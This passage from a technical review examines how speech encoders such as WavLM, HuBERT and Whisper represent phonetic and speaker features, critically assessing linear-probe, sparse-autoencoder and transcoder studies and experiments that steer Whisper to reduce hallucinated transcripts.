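The positions also follow the phones rather than a fixed stretch of time. As a recording moved from an unvoiced phone to a voiced one, the signal for "the next phone is voiced" fell and the signal for "this phone is voiced" rose. On average, the two crossed at the boundary that human annotators had marked.

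This weakens one argument for superposition. If every sequence of three phones were a separate feature, 39 phones would need 39³ = 59,319 directions, far more than the encoder has dimensions. If each position in the sequence has its own set of directions, 3 × 39 = 117 are enough.

### Speakers and phones

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, compared the directions that encode speakers with those that encode phones. They averaged a model's vectors for each of 40 speakers and for each of 39 phones, then ran PCA on each set of averages to get speaker directions and phone directions. For each of the top 20 speaker directions in the largest model, they found the most similar phone direction. The cosines between these pairs averaged 0.13, and the highest was 0.26.

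The value of 0.13 is only slightly above chance, since the best match between a random direction and 39 others in the model's 512 dimensions would be about 0.1. Removing the directions is a better test. When Liu and colleagues deleted all 40 speaker directions, a linear classifier's error in identifying speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while its error on phones rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. The separation was not perfect, because two of the main directions in the combined data distinguished men from women and also carried some information about phones.

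Their models were LSTMs, an older design that processes frames in order and applies an activation function to each coordinate of its output. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the work to five transformers, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They removed the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how much variation between phones remained. Removing a speaker direction deletes a quarter of the variation along a phone direction if the two are 60 degrees apart, but less than 2% if they are about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.13).

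All the trained transformers scored high on this measure, and phones tended to be easier to identify from layers with better separation. In its last layers, an untrained HuBERT scored lower than the trained models but still fairly high, so training accounts for only part of the separation.

### Perpendicular directions need no superposition

Superposition requires overlapping directions, but these studies found mostly perpendicular ones. They also found only 79 directions for speakers and phones in a 512-dimensional space, and 40 for features and positions in a 1,024-dimensional space. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a linear projection of rank 100, which keeps at most 100 dimensions, was enough to convert one voice into another with competitive results. An encoder could store all of this along perpendicular axes that are rotated relative to its coordinates.

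Some phonetic vectors overlap, such as those for nasality and voicing. Overlap is expected when properties occur together, as nasal consonants are nearly always voiced, and it doesn't suggest that the encoder has too few dimensions to represent them separately. Superposition could still occur among features that nobody has labelled.

Feature directions would also be perpendicular if each feature had its own coordinate, because coordinate axes are perpendicular. The cosines between directions therefore can't distinguish that case from one where the features lie along rotated axes.

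### Recognising phones from their features

*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the directions to identify phones and find the boundaries between them. Its method, SPAM, measures how far each WavLM frame extends along the direction for each phonetic feature. It identifies a phone by finding the one in PanPhon whose list of features matches best. It finds boundaries by looking for sudden changes in the feature values, with some help from a spectrogram.

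The table compares this method with two conventional ones that retrain all of WavLM. All three were trained on TIMIT. Higher boundary scores and lower phone error scores are better, and the phone error scoring gives partial credit for similar phones.

| Method | Boundaries, TIMIT | Boundaries, other datasets | Phone errors, English | Phone errors, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 80.0 | 72.0 | 23.0 | 28.9 |
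| Classifying each frame | 89.6 | 69.2 | 14.5 | 34.2 |
| Learning from untimed transcripts (CTC) | 70.6 | 61.9 | 11.4 | 22.0 |

SPAM was the best method for finding boundaries in speech outside its training data, but CTC made fewer phone errors on every dataset. The directions are impressive mainly because they require so little data. Performance hardly fell when Bharadwaj and colleagues computed them from only 18 utterances, less than a minute of speech.

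SPAM can also identify phones that were not in its training data by combining features it learned from other phones, which a separate detector for each English phone could not do. Given the correct boundaries, its error was 9.4 on these new phones and 6.4 on familiar ones. This ability suggests that the useful unit in WavLM is often smaller than a phone. That would also explain why Reid's neurons in Whisper responded to families of related sounds.

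### Linear probes on Whisper

The probe evidence for Whisper concerns properties of whole recordings. Glazer and colleagues averaged the largest model's encoder vectors over time and trained a separate linear probe on each of the encoder's 32 layers.

| Property | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 25 | 94.6% |
| Clean or difficult recording | 27 | 90.0% |
| Accent (of four) | 22 | 97.0% |

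Choosing the best of 32 layers slightly inflates these figures, but they are still well above chance. The gender probe did better than Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives the output of the same encoder and answered correctly 87.8% of the time when asked the speaker's gender. Averaging over time works for gender and accent, which last for the whole clip, but it would blur most phones together, so these probes can't show whether Whisper has voicing directions like WavLM's.

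### How many coordinates do the directions use?

There is good evidence that phonetic features are linear in some encoders, especially WavLM. The claim that they are spread across many units is mostly an assumption, because none of these studies seems to have counted how many units have sizeable weights. SPAM's phone recogniser has about 47,000 parameters, or roughly 46 directions with 1,024 weights each, but nearly all the weights in a direction could be close to zero.

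It is reasonable to assume that phonetic features are directions across many units in the residual stream, because its axes are close to arbitrary. Chowdhury and colleagues' results for gender and recording channel also suggest this, but they didn't study phones.

The number of units a direction runs across would be easy to estimate. If the direction is scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1, the estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the weights' fourth powers. This gives 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate and 1,024 if it is spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions gives about 341, so a voicing vector that scored 20 would be unusually concentrated. The coordinates would first need a common scale, because a few with very large values could otherwise dominate the result.

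Even a score near 341 would describe only the residual stream. A single voicing neuron in the hidden layer could still produce a widely spread direction there. To check for such a neuron, one could compare the direction with the value vectors of all 4,096 neurons in each of WavLM's blocks and see whether any one of them nearly matches it.

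## How does a sparse autoencoder look for features spread across units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions, called its dictionary, from a model's activations and describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. It doesn't need labels, unlike most of the methods that found voicing and other phonetic directions. PCA and independent component analysis also work without labels, but in their usual forms they can't find more directions than a layer has coordinates. Researchers use SAEs to look for features in superposition because SAEs don't have this limit.

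### The equations

For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

z = σ(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + c

E is the SAE's encoder and D is its decoder (neither is related to Whisper's encoder and decoder). Each number in z is the activation of one latent, or dictionary entry. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and b and c are constants learned in training. Column i of E determines when latent i is active, and row i of D is the direction that latent adds to x̂.

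Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Minimising this loss alone wouldn't isolate features. If σ is ReLU, two latents per coordinate (one for positive values, one for negative) can copy any input exactly, so 1,536 latents could rebuild HuBERT BASE's 768-number vectors without telling us anything about them. Researchers therefore also force z to be sparse.

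The older way is an L1 penalty, which adds λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) to the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. If a single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 should have the value 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, that is 0.9 instead of 1. Training could also reduce the penalty without turning any latents off, by making z small and the decoder vectors long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

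Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, but a silent frame gets as many as a frame with two people talking over music. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest n × k values across a batch of n inputs instead. With two invented frames and k = 2, the two rules give:

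| Frame | Values before the cut | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near silence | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Laughter over speech | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 |

After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so a frame's latents don't depend on which other frames are processed with it. In a small language model, Bussmann and colleagues found from one to more than 80 active latents per input.

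For *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT using BatchTopK with k = 50. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reuses the Whisper SAEs and describes exactly 50 latents as active at every step, but BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per step.

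### Three sounds in two dimensions

The three-feature code from the first section shows how an SAE can succeed or fail. It places [m] at (1, 0), [s] at (−0.5, 0.866) and laughter at (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions and uses them in both E and D, with ReLU as σ and no constants.

| Present in the frame | Input | Latents | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| [m] | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
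| [m] and [s] | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.433) |
| [m] at 0.7, [s] at 0.5, laughter at 0.3 | (0.3, 0.173) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0) |

In the second row, the input's inner products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, and the decoder adds half of [m] to half of [s]. The result points in the right direction but is half the correct length. The third row uses strengths from an example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that row, two of the three features are missing from the latents.

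The second row is wrong because the encoder has to find the latents in one step. The dictionary could rebuild the input exactly from a full [m] plus a full [s], but the [s] direction partly cancels [m], and the encoder can't distinguish a partly cancelled [m] from a weak one. A slower method that searched for the best weights for each input would find (1, 1, 0), but no choice of E and b would give the right latents for every sound on its own and every pair.

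Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE fully recovers the true features when they are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one. They concluded that SAEs generally fail to fully recover features that are less sparse. Aparin and colleagues cite this work as a theoretical justification for SAEs' ability to extract single features, but the proof covers only extreme sparsity, and the features in speech may not be that sparse.

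### Is speech sparse enough?

Every frame of speech has a phone, neighbouring phones, a voice, a recording channel and some background noise, and voiced frames also have a pitch. These properties always occur together, so their features can interfere with one another, but the interference is less damaging in 768 dimensions than in two. If feature directions were random, the inner product of two of them would typically be about 0.036, positive or negative. With 10 other features active at strength 1, the readout for an absent feature would typically be off by about 0.11, and with 50 active, by about 0.26. A threshold could remove most errors of that size, but it would also remove weak features that were present.

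An SAE is better suited to features that are absent most of the time. Each phone meets this condition, as does each speaker if the training data includes many speakers. Gender is a poor fit. An SAE can still represent it with one latent for men and one for women, but one of the two would be active in every frame of speech. Pitch is a quantity rather than something present or absent, so an SAE might represent it with one latent whose activation varies or with several latents for different ranges.

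Speech also changes slowly compared with the 20-millisecond frames. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK in effect assumes that the latents for different inputs are independent. But a voice or the hum of a fridge lasts for hundreds of frames, and the SAE has to detect it again in each one.

Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, but left out the results because the latents weren't sparse enough. It would be reasonable to trust an SAE more on phones and brief events such as coughs than on properties that last for a whole recording.

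### Dictionary size and dead latents

The researcher chooses the number of latents, usually as a multiple of the vector's width. Aparin and colleagues used eight times the width, which gives 6,144 latents for HuBERT BASE and Whisper small. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

Many latents may end up unused. If a latent stops being active, it no longer affects the rebuilt vector, so the reconstruction loss no longer changes its weights. A latent is commonly called dead if it has been inactive for 10 million inputs. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, about 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% were dead when they took no steps to prevent this.

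They reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that this loss gives dead latents a training signal again. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that more latents still counted as dead despite the auxiliary loss when BatchTopK allowed only 15 active latents on average, though these latents occasionally activated.

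Aparin and colleagues trained their speech SAEs without an auxiliary loss, so 6,144 is an upper limit on the number of latents in use, not an estimate of how many features an encoder has.

### Finding the units behind a latent

A latent's decoder vector has one entry for each unit the SAE reconstructs. When the latent's activation rises by 1, each unit's reconstructed value changes by that unit's entry. If one entry is large and the rest are close to zero, a single unit holds the feature, but if hundreds are similar in size, the feature is distributed. The previous section's estimate of how many units a direction spans also applies to decoder vectors.

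The encoder vector can be misleading for this purpose because some of its weights may only cancel other features. In the earlier example with voicing and loudness, a good encoder vector for voicing would be (1, −1), like the linear probe's, but the decoder vector would be (1, 0) because voicing changes only coordinate 1.

The entries of a feature's decoder vector correspond to neurons only if the sparse autoencoder was trained on the feed-forward hidden layer. If it was trained on the residual stream, a decoder vector spread across many entries doesn't show how many neurons produced the feature.

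### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one latent into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary might have one latent for all nasal consonants, a larger one might have separate latents for [m], [n] and [ng], and a still larger one might separate [m] at the start of a word from [m] at the end. All three could be accurate, but the number of "nasal features" would depend mainly on the dictionary size the researcher picked.

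Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role, is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a language model's SAE that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its decoder vector included some of the "starts with s" direction. After they removed that part of the vector, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

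The sparsity requirement causes it. Suppose, again as an invention, that an encoder stores nasality along (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes [m] from other nasals along (0, 1). A frame of [n] is then (1, 0), and a frame of [m] is (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can rebuild both frames exactly:

| Dictionary | Decoder vectors | Latents for [n] | Latents for [m] | Sum for [m] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
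| Features kept apart | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Nasality absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses fewer active latents and has a smaller L1 penalty, so training favours it. Its first latent responds to [n] and [ng] but not to [m], so a researcher who examined it might wrongly conclude that the encoder doesn't treat [m] as nasal.

Chanin and colleagues showed the same thing with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

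Phones and phonetic features are related in this way, because every [m] is nasal and nearly every [m] is voiced. An SAE could therefore produce clean latents for individual phones even if the encoder builds those phones from shared directions for voicing and nasality, as WavLM seems to. Finding a latent for [m] wouldn't establish that the encoder itself represents [m] as a single feature.

### A sparse description need not be the model's own

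An SAE can also score well on the three-sound code while learning the wrong features. Suppose it has six latents instead of three, spaced 60 degrees apart, and only one can be active at a time. Three point along [m], [s] and laughter, and the other three point along the sums of each pair, which also have length 1. This SAE reconstructs each sound alone and every equal pair perfectly with one active latent. The correct dictionary needs two active latents for a pair, so the wrong one scores better when judged by reconstruction and sparsity together.

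Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could have a latent for every possible vector, and so reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure.

Real SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The unexplained part could include features the model uses. Steering is a better test of whether a latent affects the model's output, though a direction that mixes several features can also have a clear effect.

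### Transcoders

An SAE reconstructs a vector x from one place in a model. A transcoder uses the same equations, but it takes the input x to a feed-forward part and predicts that part's output, so its reconstruction loss is ‖FFN(x) − x̂‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖². Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed transcoders for language models because tracing an SAE feature through a feed-forward part can involve too many neurons to follow. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a larger set of latents, only a few of which are active at once. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs.

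*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version that also predicts a layer's contributions to the outputs of all later feed-forward parts.

Like a neuron, a transcoder latent takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to the stream. Researchers can therefore compare its encoder vector directly with a neuron's key, and its decoder vector with that neuron's value. If both match, the latent duplicates the neuron.

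### What would support the distributed view, and what would count against it?

If speech features are distributed, the SAE latents that capture them should each have large decoder weights on many neurons, rather than on just one. If the features are also in superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a large enough SAE should find more interpretable latents than the layer has neurons.

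| Measurement in the hidden layer | One neuron per feature | Distributed, no superposition | Distributed, with superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of latents compared with neurons | About equal | Higher | Higher |
| Sizeable weights in a decoder vector | About one | Many | Many |
| Distinct latents that recur when training is repeated | At most the number of neurons | At most the number of neurons | More than the number of neurons |

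An SAE sets most of its latents to zero, so in the first comparison they will look more selective than neurons unless the neurons get a similar cut-off. The latents and neurons should also come from the same place in the model. Templeton and colleagues compared latents in the residual stream with the neurons in all earlier layers, and for 82% of the latents they found no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. That fits the distributed view, but a residual-stream latent may combine contributions from several layers, so the result doesn't show how features are stored in any one hidden layer.

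Counting latents can mislead too. Suppose [m] and laughter each have their own neuron and sometimes occur together. An SAE that allows only one active latent at a time could learn a third latent for the combination, and learn it again in every training run. It would then have three stable latents for two neurons, even though there is no superposition. The count should exclude latents that merely combine others.

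The distributed view would be in doubt if most latents in the hidden layer matched single neurons, if neurons were just as selective after the same cut-off, or if the latents that didn't match a neuron changed with every training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports results much like these for transcoders in language models. In 13 published transcoders, latents that closely matched a single neuron were generally a minority of the dictionary but produced a large share of all activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, that share rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Early layers had far fewer matches.

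They also trained their own transcoders twice from different random starting points. In the largest, with about a million latents, only 22,000 appeared in both runs, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. The other 11,500, which could include features spread across units, accounted for only about 3% of activations.

Neurons did worse when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones, much as Reid found in Whisper. Neurons were also poor at detecting specific pairs of words. For 75.6% of the pairs tested, the best transcoder latent had the right pair in its top example, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the language model itself represents such pairs or the transcoder constructs them.

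The study's results may not carry over to speech encoders. Its models process text and use gated units, and it didn't examine SAEs on the residual stream, where most work on speech has been done.

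## What have sparse autoencoders found in speech encoders?

Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from Whisper and HuBERT have found latents that respond to phones, pauses, laughter and many other recognisable sounds. A classifier can often detect a property from a few latents, but researchers have had to remove hundreds or thousands of them to make some properties undetectable. Most of these autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, not the feed-forward hidden layer.

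### Early dictionaries on Whisper

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid trained SAEs on two blocks of Whisper tiny and listened to the top-activating clips, as she had done for neurons. In block 2, one latent responded to "an", "in" and "on", another to the vowel in "time" and "try", and a third to the "l" in "lost". In block 3, her example latents responded to "r", "n" and "p". She described the latents as highly interpretable, but she gave only these six examples and didn't label a consecutive run of latents, so her results don't show what share of them a listener could name.

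Sadov repeated the experiment on block 2 with 200 latents, fewer than the 384 coordinates of the stream in Whisper tiny. A dictionary that small can't reveal more features than dimensions, and Sadov thought it probably had too few latents to give each feature its own. Its latents tended to respond to groups of similar phones, such as "ch" and "sh". Latent 17 was active at word boundaries, even where the speaker didn't pause. When Sadov turned down latent 30, "th" disappeared from several places in a transcript.

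He also trained a larger TopK dictionary on the same block. It had latents for "w", "m", "r" and "p/b", and one for microphone or mouth noise. Many others were dead, despite the auxiliary loss meant to prevent this.

In Whisper large-v3, Sadov found latents for "s", "t/d" and the word "you". Other latents tracked the structure of the recording, such as silence before speech or the start of speech after a silence. Latent 7744 was active in gaps between words where a writer would put a comma. Scaling it up by a factor of 100 added many commas to the transcript.

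The comma result shows that this direction can affect the transcript. But an activation 100 times its usual size is far outside the range the decoder normally receives, so the test doesn't establish that Whisper uses the direction to place commas when it transcribes ordinary speech. Switching the latent off and counting the commas that disappear would be better evidence.

Sadov trained another dictionary on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, to look for latents that respond to background noise. One latent responded to laughter and another to keyboard clacking. Others responded to odd mixtures, such as sirens with animal and infant cries, or animal bleating with human laughter and bird calls. A siren and a crying baby both produce a loud, wavering tone, so it is unclear whether these latents combine several categories or detect one sound that the categories share. The same is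 true of Reid's neuron for "sh", "ch" and "j".

### Do the same latents appear when training is repeated?

In *AudioSAE*, published in February 2026, Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, with an average of 50 active per frame, and was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio. About 40% of the audio was speech, 45% was music and 15% was other sounds. SAEs with four times as many latents reconstructed the activations about equally well.

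Two training runs can produce different dictionaries from the same activations, so a latent that appears in only one run may be an accident of training. Aparin and colleagues compared latents by dividing the number of frames in which both were active by the number in which at least one was, and counted a pair as a match if the result was above 0.5. Two latents that are each active in 100 frames must share at least 67 of them to match.

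Unrelated latents would rarely match by chance. Even if each were active in half of all frames, their expected score would be only a third, and most latents were active in fewer than a tenth of frames.

The table shows how many of the 6,144 latents had a match on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. A "new seed" means a second training run from a different random starting point.

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
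|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, new seed | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| HuBERT, same run at halfway | 1,532 | 2,495 | 3,637 | 5,049 | 4,340 |
| Whisper, same run at halfway | 1,277 | 1,987 | 1,610 | 3,746 | 4,650 |
| HuBERT against Whisper | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |

Aparin and colleagues report that over 50% of latents recur across random seeds. For HuBERT, this is true of layers 10 and 12 but not of the three earlier layers in the table. The share also depends on the recordings. In every layer tested, fewer than half of the latents recurred on a collection of sound effects, and on music only layer 10 exceeded half, at 55%.

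These percentages probably understate the stability of the latents that the SAE uses, because a dead latent can't match anything. Aparin and colleagues found that the number of live latents was always at least 1,536, twice the number of coordinates in these models. Even if layer 1 had just 1,536 live latents, the 419 matches would be only 27% of them.

The Whisper results don't test the claim, because they compare the finished SAE with an earlier version from the same training run, not with one trained from a new seed. This test is easier, since a latent passes if it keeps its role during the second half of training. In layer 12 of HuBERT, 4,340 latents passed it but only 3,164 recurred with a new seed. The 4,650 latents that passed in Whisper are therefore not an estimate of how many would recur with a new seed.

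The HuBERT counts are more informative about superposition. In four of the five layers, the number of latents that recurred exceeded the stream's 768 coordinates. In layer 10, only 352 latents had a near-duplicate within the same dictionary, so duplicates can't explain the 4,295 matches. We would expect this if HuBERT stored more features than it has dimensions.

But some of the recurring latents may each represent a range of one quantity, such as pitch, or a common combination of features. Aparin and colleagues didn't separate these from the rest, so the number of recurring latents isn't a count of HuBERT's features.

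Hardly any latents matched between HuBERT and Whisper. Aparin and colleagues think this is because HuBERT learned from audio alone and Whisper learned from transcripts. The matching rule may also have missed some similar latents. Suppose a latent in each model responds to the same short sound for three frames, but one starts a frame later. They share two frames out of four, which gives a score of 0.5, too low to count as a match. Allowing a shift of a frame or two would show how many such pairs the rule missed.

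### Naming the latents

Aparin and colleagues aligned phone labels with 1,000 audiobook clips and labelled a latent with a phone if that phone made up more than half of the frames in which the latent was active. They counted a frame as correctly recognised if any of its active latents had the right label. By this measure, accuracy in the last layer was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

The rule is generous because a frame can have many active latents, and only one has to be right. A frame of [n] would count as correct even if the latents for [m] and [d] were active along with the one for [n]. If 10 latents had random names from a set of 39 phones, at least one would be right 23% of the time. With 50 latents, this would rise to 73%. These figures don't estimate chance performance in Aparin and colleagues' test, because the real names aren't random and the test uses a threshold for counting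 a latent as active. The result is still good evidence that most phones have latents that respond mainly to them. To find out how well the latents identify a phone, researchers would have to use them to produce a single answer per frame.

Aparin and colleagues also searched for single latents that could detect labelled sounds. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the target sounds it finds. A perfect score is 1, and they accepted latents that scored above 0.5.

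In HuBERT, a latent in layer 4 detected whispered speech with an F1 of 0.6. Both encoders had latents for laughter, sighs and sneezes. The search tried many thresholds on thousands of latents and kept the best, so some of the chosen latents would probably do worse on new recordings.

No latent reliably detected breathing or animal sounds, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent these in a distributed way. For animal sounds, the label may be too broad. If a latent detected every bird and nothing else, and birds made up a quarter of the animal clips, its F1 would be 0.4 and the search would reject it. An encoder could therefore have an accurate latent for each kind of animal but none that passes for animal sounds as a whole. An automatic search in the same study did find a latent for "birds chirping".

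Like Wu and colleagues' method for neurons, that automatic search summarised captions, but it captioned only the frames in which a latent was active, after joining them into two-second clips. It also found latents for ringing alarms, high-pitched beeping and guitar playing, none of which were in the dataset's labels. It was poor at identifying phones. For example, it described a latent for "ba" as "a man is speaking".

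Averaging spectrograms worked better for some speech latents. Aparin and colleagues took one second of audio around each frame that strongly activated a latent, then averaged the spectrograms. In layer 11 of HuBERT, this revealed one latent for the start of speech and another for the end, similar to those Sadov found in Whisper large-v3.

The dictionaries also separated speech from other audio. In most layers of both models, the latents that were more active for speech overlapped little with those for music or noise. Nearly all the noise latents also counted as music latents, which may be partly because the training data contained three times as much music as noise.

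### Few latents to detect a vowel, many to remove it

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues measured how many latents carry a property. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between classes, relative to how much their activation varied within each class. They then tested whether a classifier could still identify the property using only the highest-ranked latents. In a second test, they removed the highest-ranked latents until the classifier failed.

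About 10 to 150 latents were enough for two-class tasks, such as telling men from women or clean speech from noisy speech. The five-class tasks, accent and emotion, needed 500 to 3,000. Removing accent information took about 2,000, which is within the range the five-class tasks needed for detection. Aparin and colleagues argue that needing few latents for detection but many for removal is a sign of redundancy and distributed encoding, but the accent result alone doesn't show much of a gap between the two.

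Vowels show a much clearer gap between the few latents needed to recognise a sound and the many that carry information about it. Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the names of letters. One or two latents in HuBERT's 9th layer were enough to recognise a single vowel letter with high accuracy, and so were one or two of the layer's original coordinates. In the 12th layer, they had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, to reach the point where a classifier could hardly recognise "A".

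Removing latents for "A" was fairly selective, because the classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the dictionary had been removed. At least some latents must therefore distinguish "A" from the other vowels.

The figure of 1,152 depends heavily on whether the classifier is regularised, meaning penalised for large weights. Aparin and colleagues retrained it without regularisation after each removal. With standard regularisation, they had to remove only 160 to 400 latents. They prefer the unregularised classifier because it can use any information that remains, but they report that training it was unstable because they had more latents than training recordings.

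A classifier can also recover a vowel from many latents that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose the average activation of each of 1,000 latents differs by a tenth of a standard deviation between "A" and the other vowels. If the activations were normally distributed, a classifier that used one of these latents would be right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the latents also varied independently, a classifier that used all 1,000 would be right 94% of the time. Real latents aren't independent, but the example shows how a classifier could still detect "A" after the removal of every latent that a listener would name "A".

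#### What the removal counts measure

Aparin and colleagues conclude that phonetic information is inherently distributed, by which they mean spread over many latents. The number of latents doesn't show how many coordinates hold a feature. A feature could have one latent whose decoder vector has sizeable weights on all 768 coordinates, or 500 latents whose decoder vectors each have sizeable weights on only a few. *AudioSAE* doesn't report how many sizeable weights the decoder vectors have.

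Another reason a vowel might involve hundreds of latents is that HuBERT may have several separate cues to "A", such as its pitch, its length, and information about the sounds before and after it. A classifier could use any of these cues after the others were removed, so the redundancy would be real and in the encoder.

Alternatively, the SAE may have split one feature into many latents, for example one for each speaker's "A" or for each stage of the vowel. The redundancy would then be in the SAE's dictionary. A separate experiment by Aparin and colleagues gives slight evidence for splitting. They compared latents with brain activity recorded from 19 people listening to audiobooks. Only about 1% of the Whisper latents and 1.5% of the HuBERT latents correlated significantly with brain activity. Many of those were active mostly on particular vowels, but not on every instance of them.

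Researchers could test for splitting by repeating the removal with dictionaries of different sizes, and Aparin and colleagues have already trained some that are four times as large. If splitting is responsible, the number of latents that must be removed should rise with dictionary size. Researchers could also check whether the decoder vectors of the removed latents mostly lie in a few dimensions, which would suggest that the latents are pieces of one feature pointing in similar directions rather than separate cues.

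Comparing speech with text doesn't resolve this either. Aparin and colleagues note that studies of language models have removed gender or occupation from activations with only tens of latents. But those studies used other dictionaries, and the vowel experiment shows that changing only the classifier's penalty can change the count severalfold.

### Steering Whisper away from false transcripts

When Whisper receives noise or music, it sometimes transcribes speech that isn't there, which researchers call hallucination. Steering latents to prevent hallucinations is a causal test of what those latents do.

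Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues counted a clip without speech as a false detection when this probability was below 0.5. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the latents and chose the 100 latents with the largest weights. While Whisper ran, they lowered the latents that predicted a false detection and raised those that predicted a correct result.

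The table shows the share of non-speech clips with false detections in three datasets, and the word error rate on real speech. The second row shows the results of replacing Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without steering.

| Setting | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper unchanged | 33% | 27% | 51% | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
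| 100 latents, strength 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 100 latents, strength 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

Aparin and colleagues report that at strength 1, the average rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, with a small rise in word errors. At strength 3, there were almost no false detections, but Whisper could hardly transcribe speech.

Part of the improvement at strength 1 came from inserting the SAE, which alone lowered the average false detection rate to 30%. This was mostly because of a large drop on WHAM that Aparin and colleagues say needs further study. The SAE may have failed to reconstruct something in the activations that contributed to false detections. Measured from 30%, steering removed a little over 60% of false detections, not 70%.

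The effect also came from a group of latents. With only 10 latents at strength 3, the rates were 19%, 14% and 24%, and with a single latent they were no lower than with the SAE alone. When Aparin and colleagues chose the 100 latents using Musan, strength 3 raised word error to 13.9%, compared with 98.4% when they used FSD50K, while false detections stayed between 1% and 4%. They don't report steering 100 random latents as a control.

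### Steering with and without an SAE

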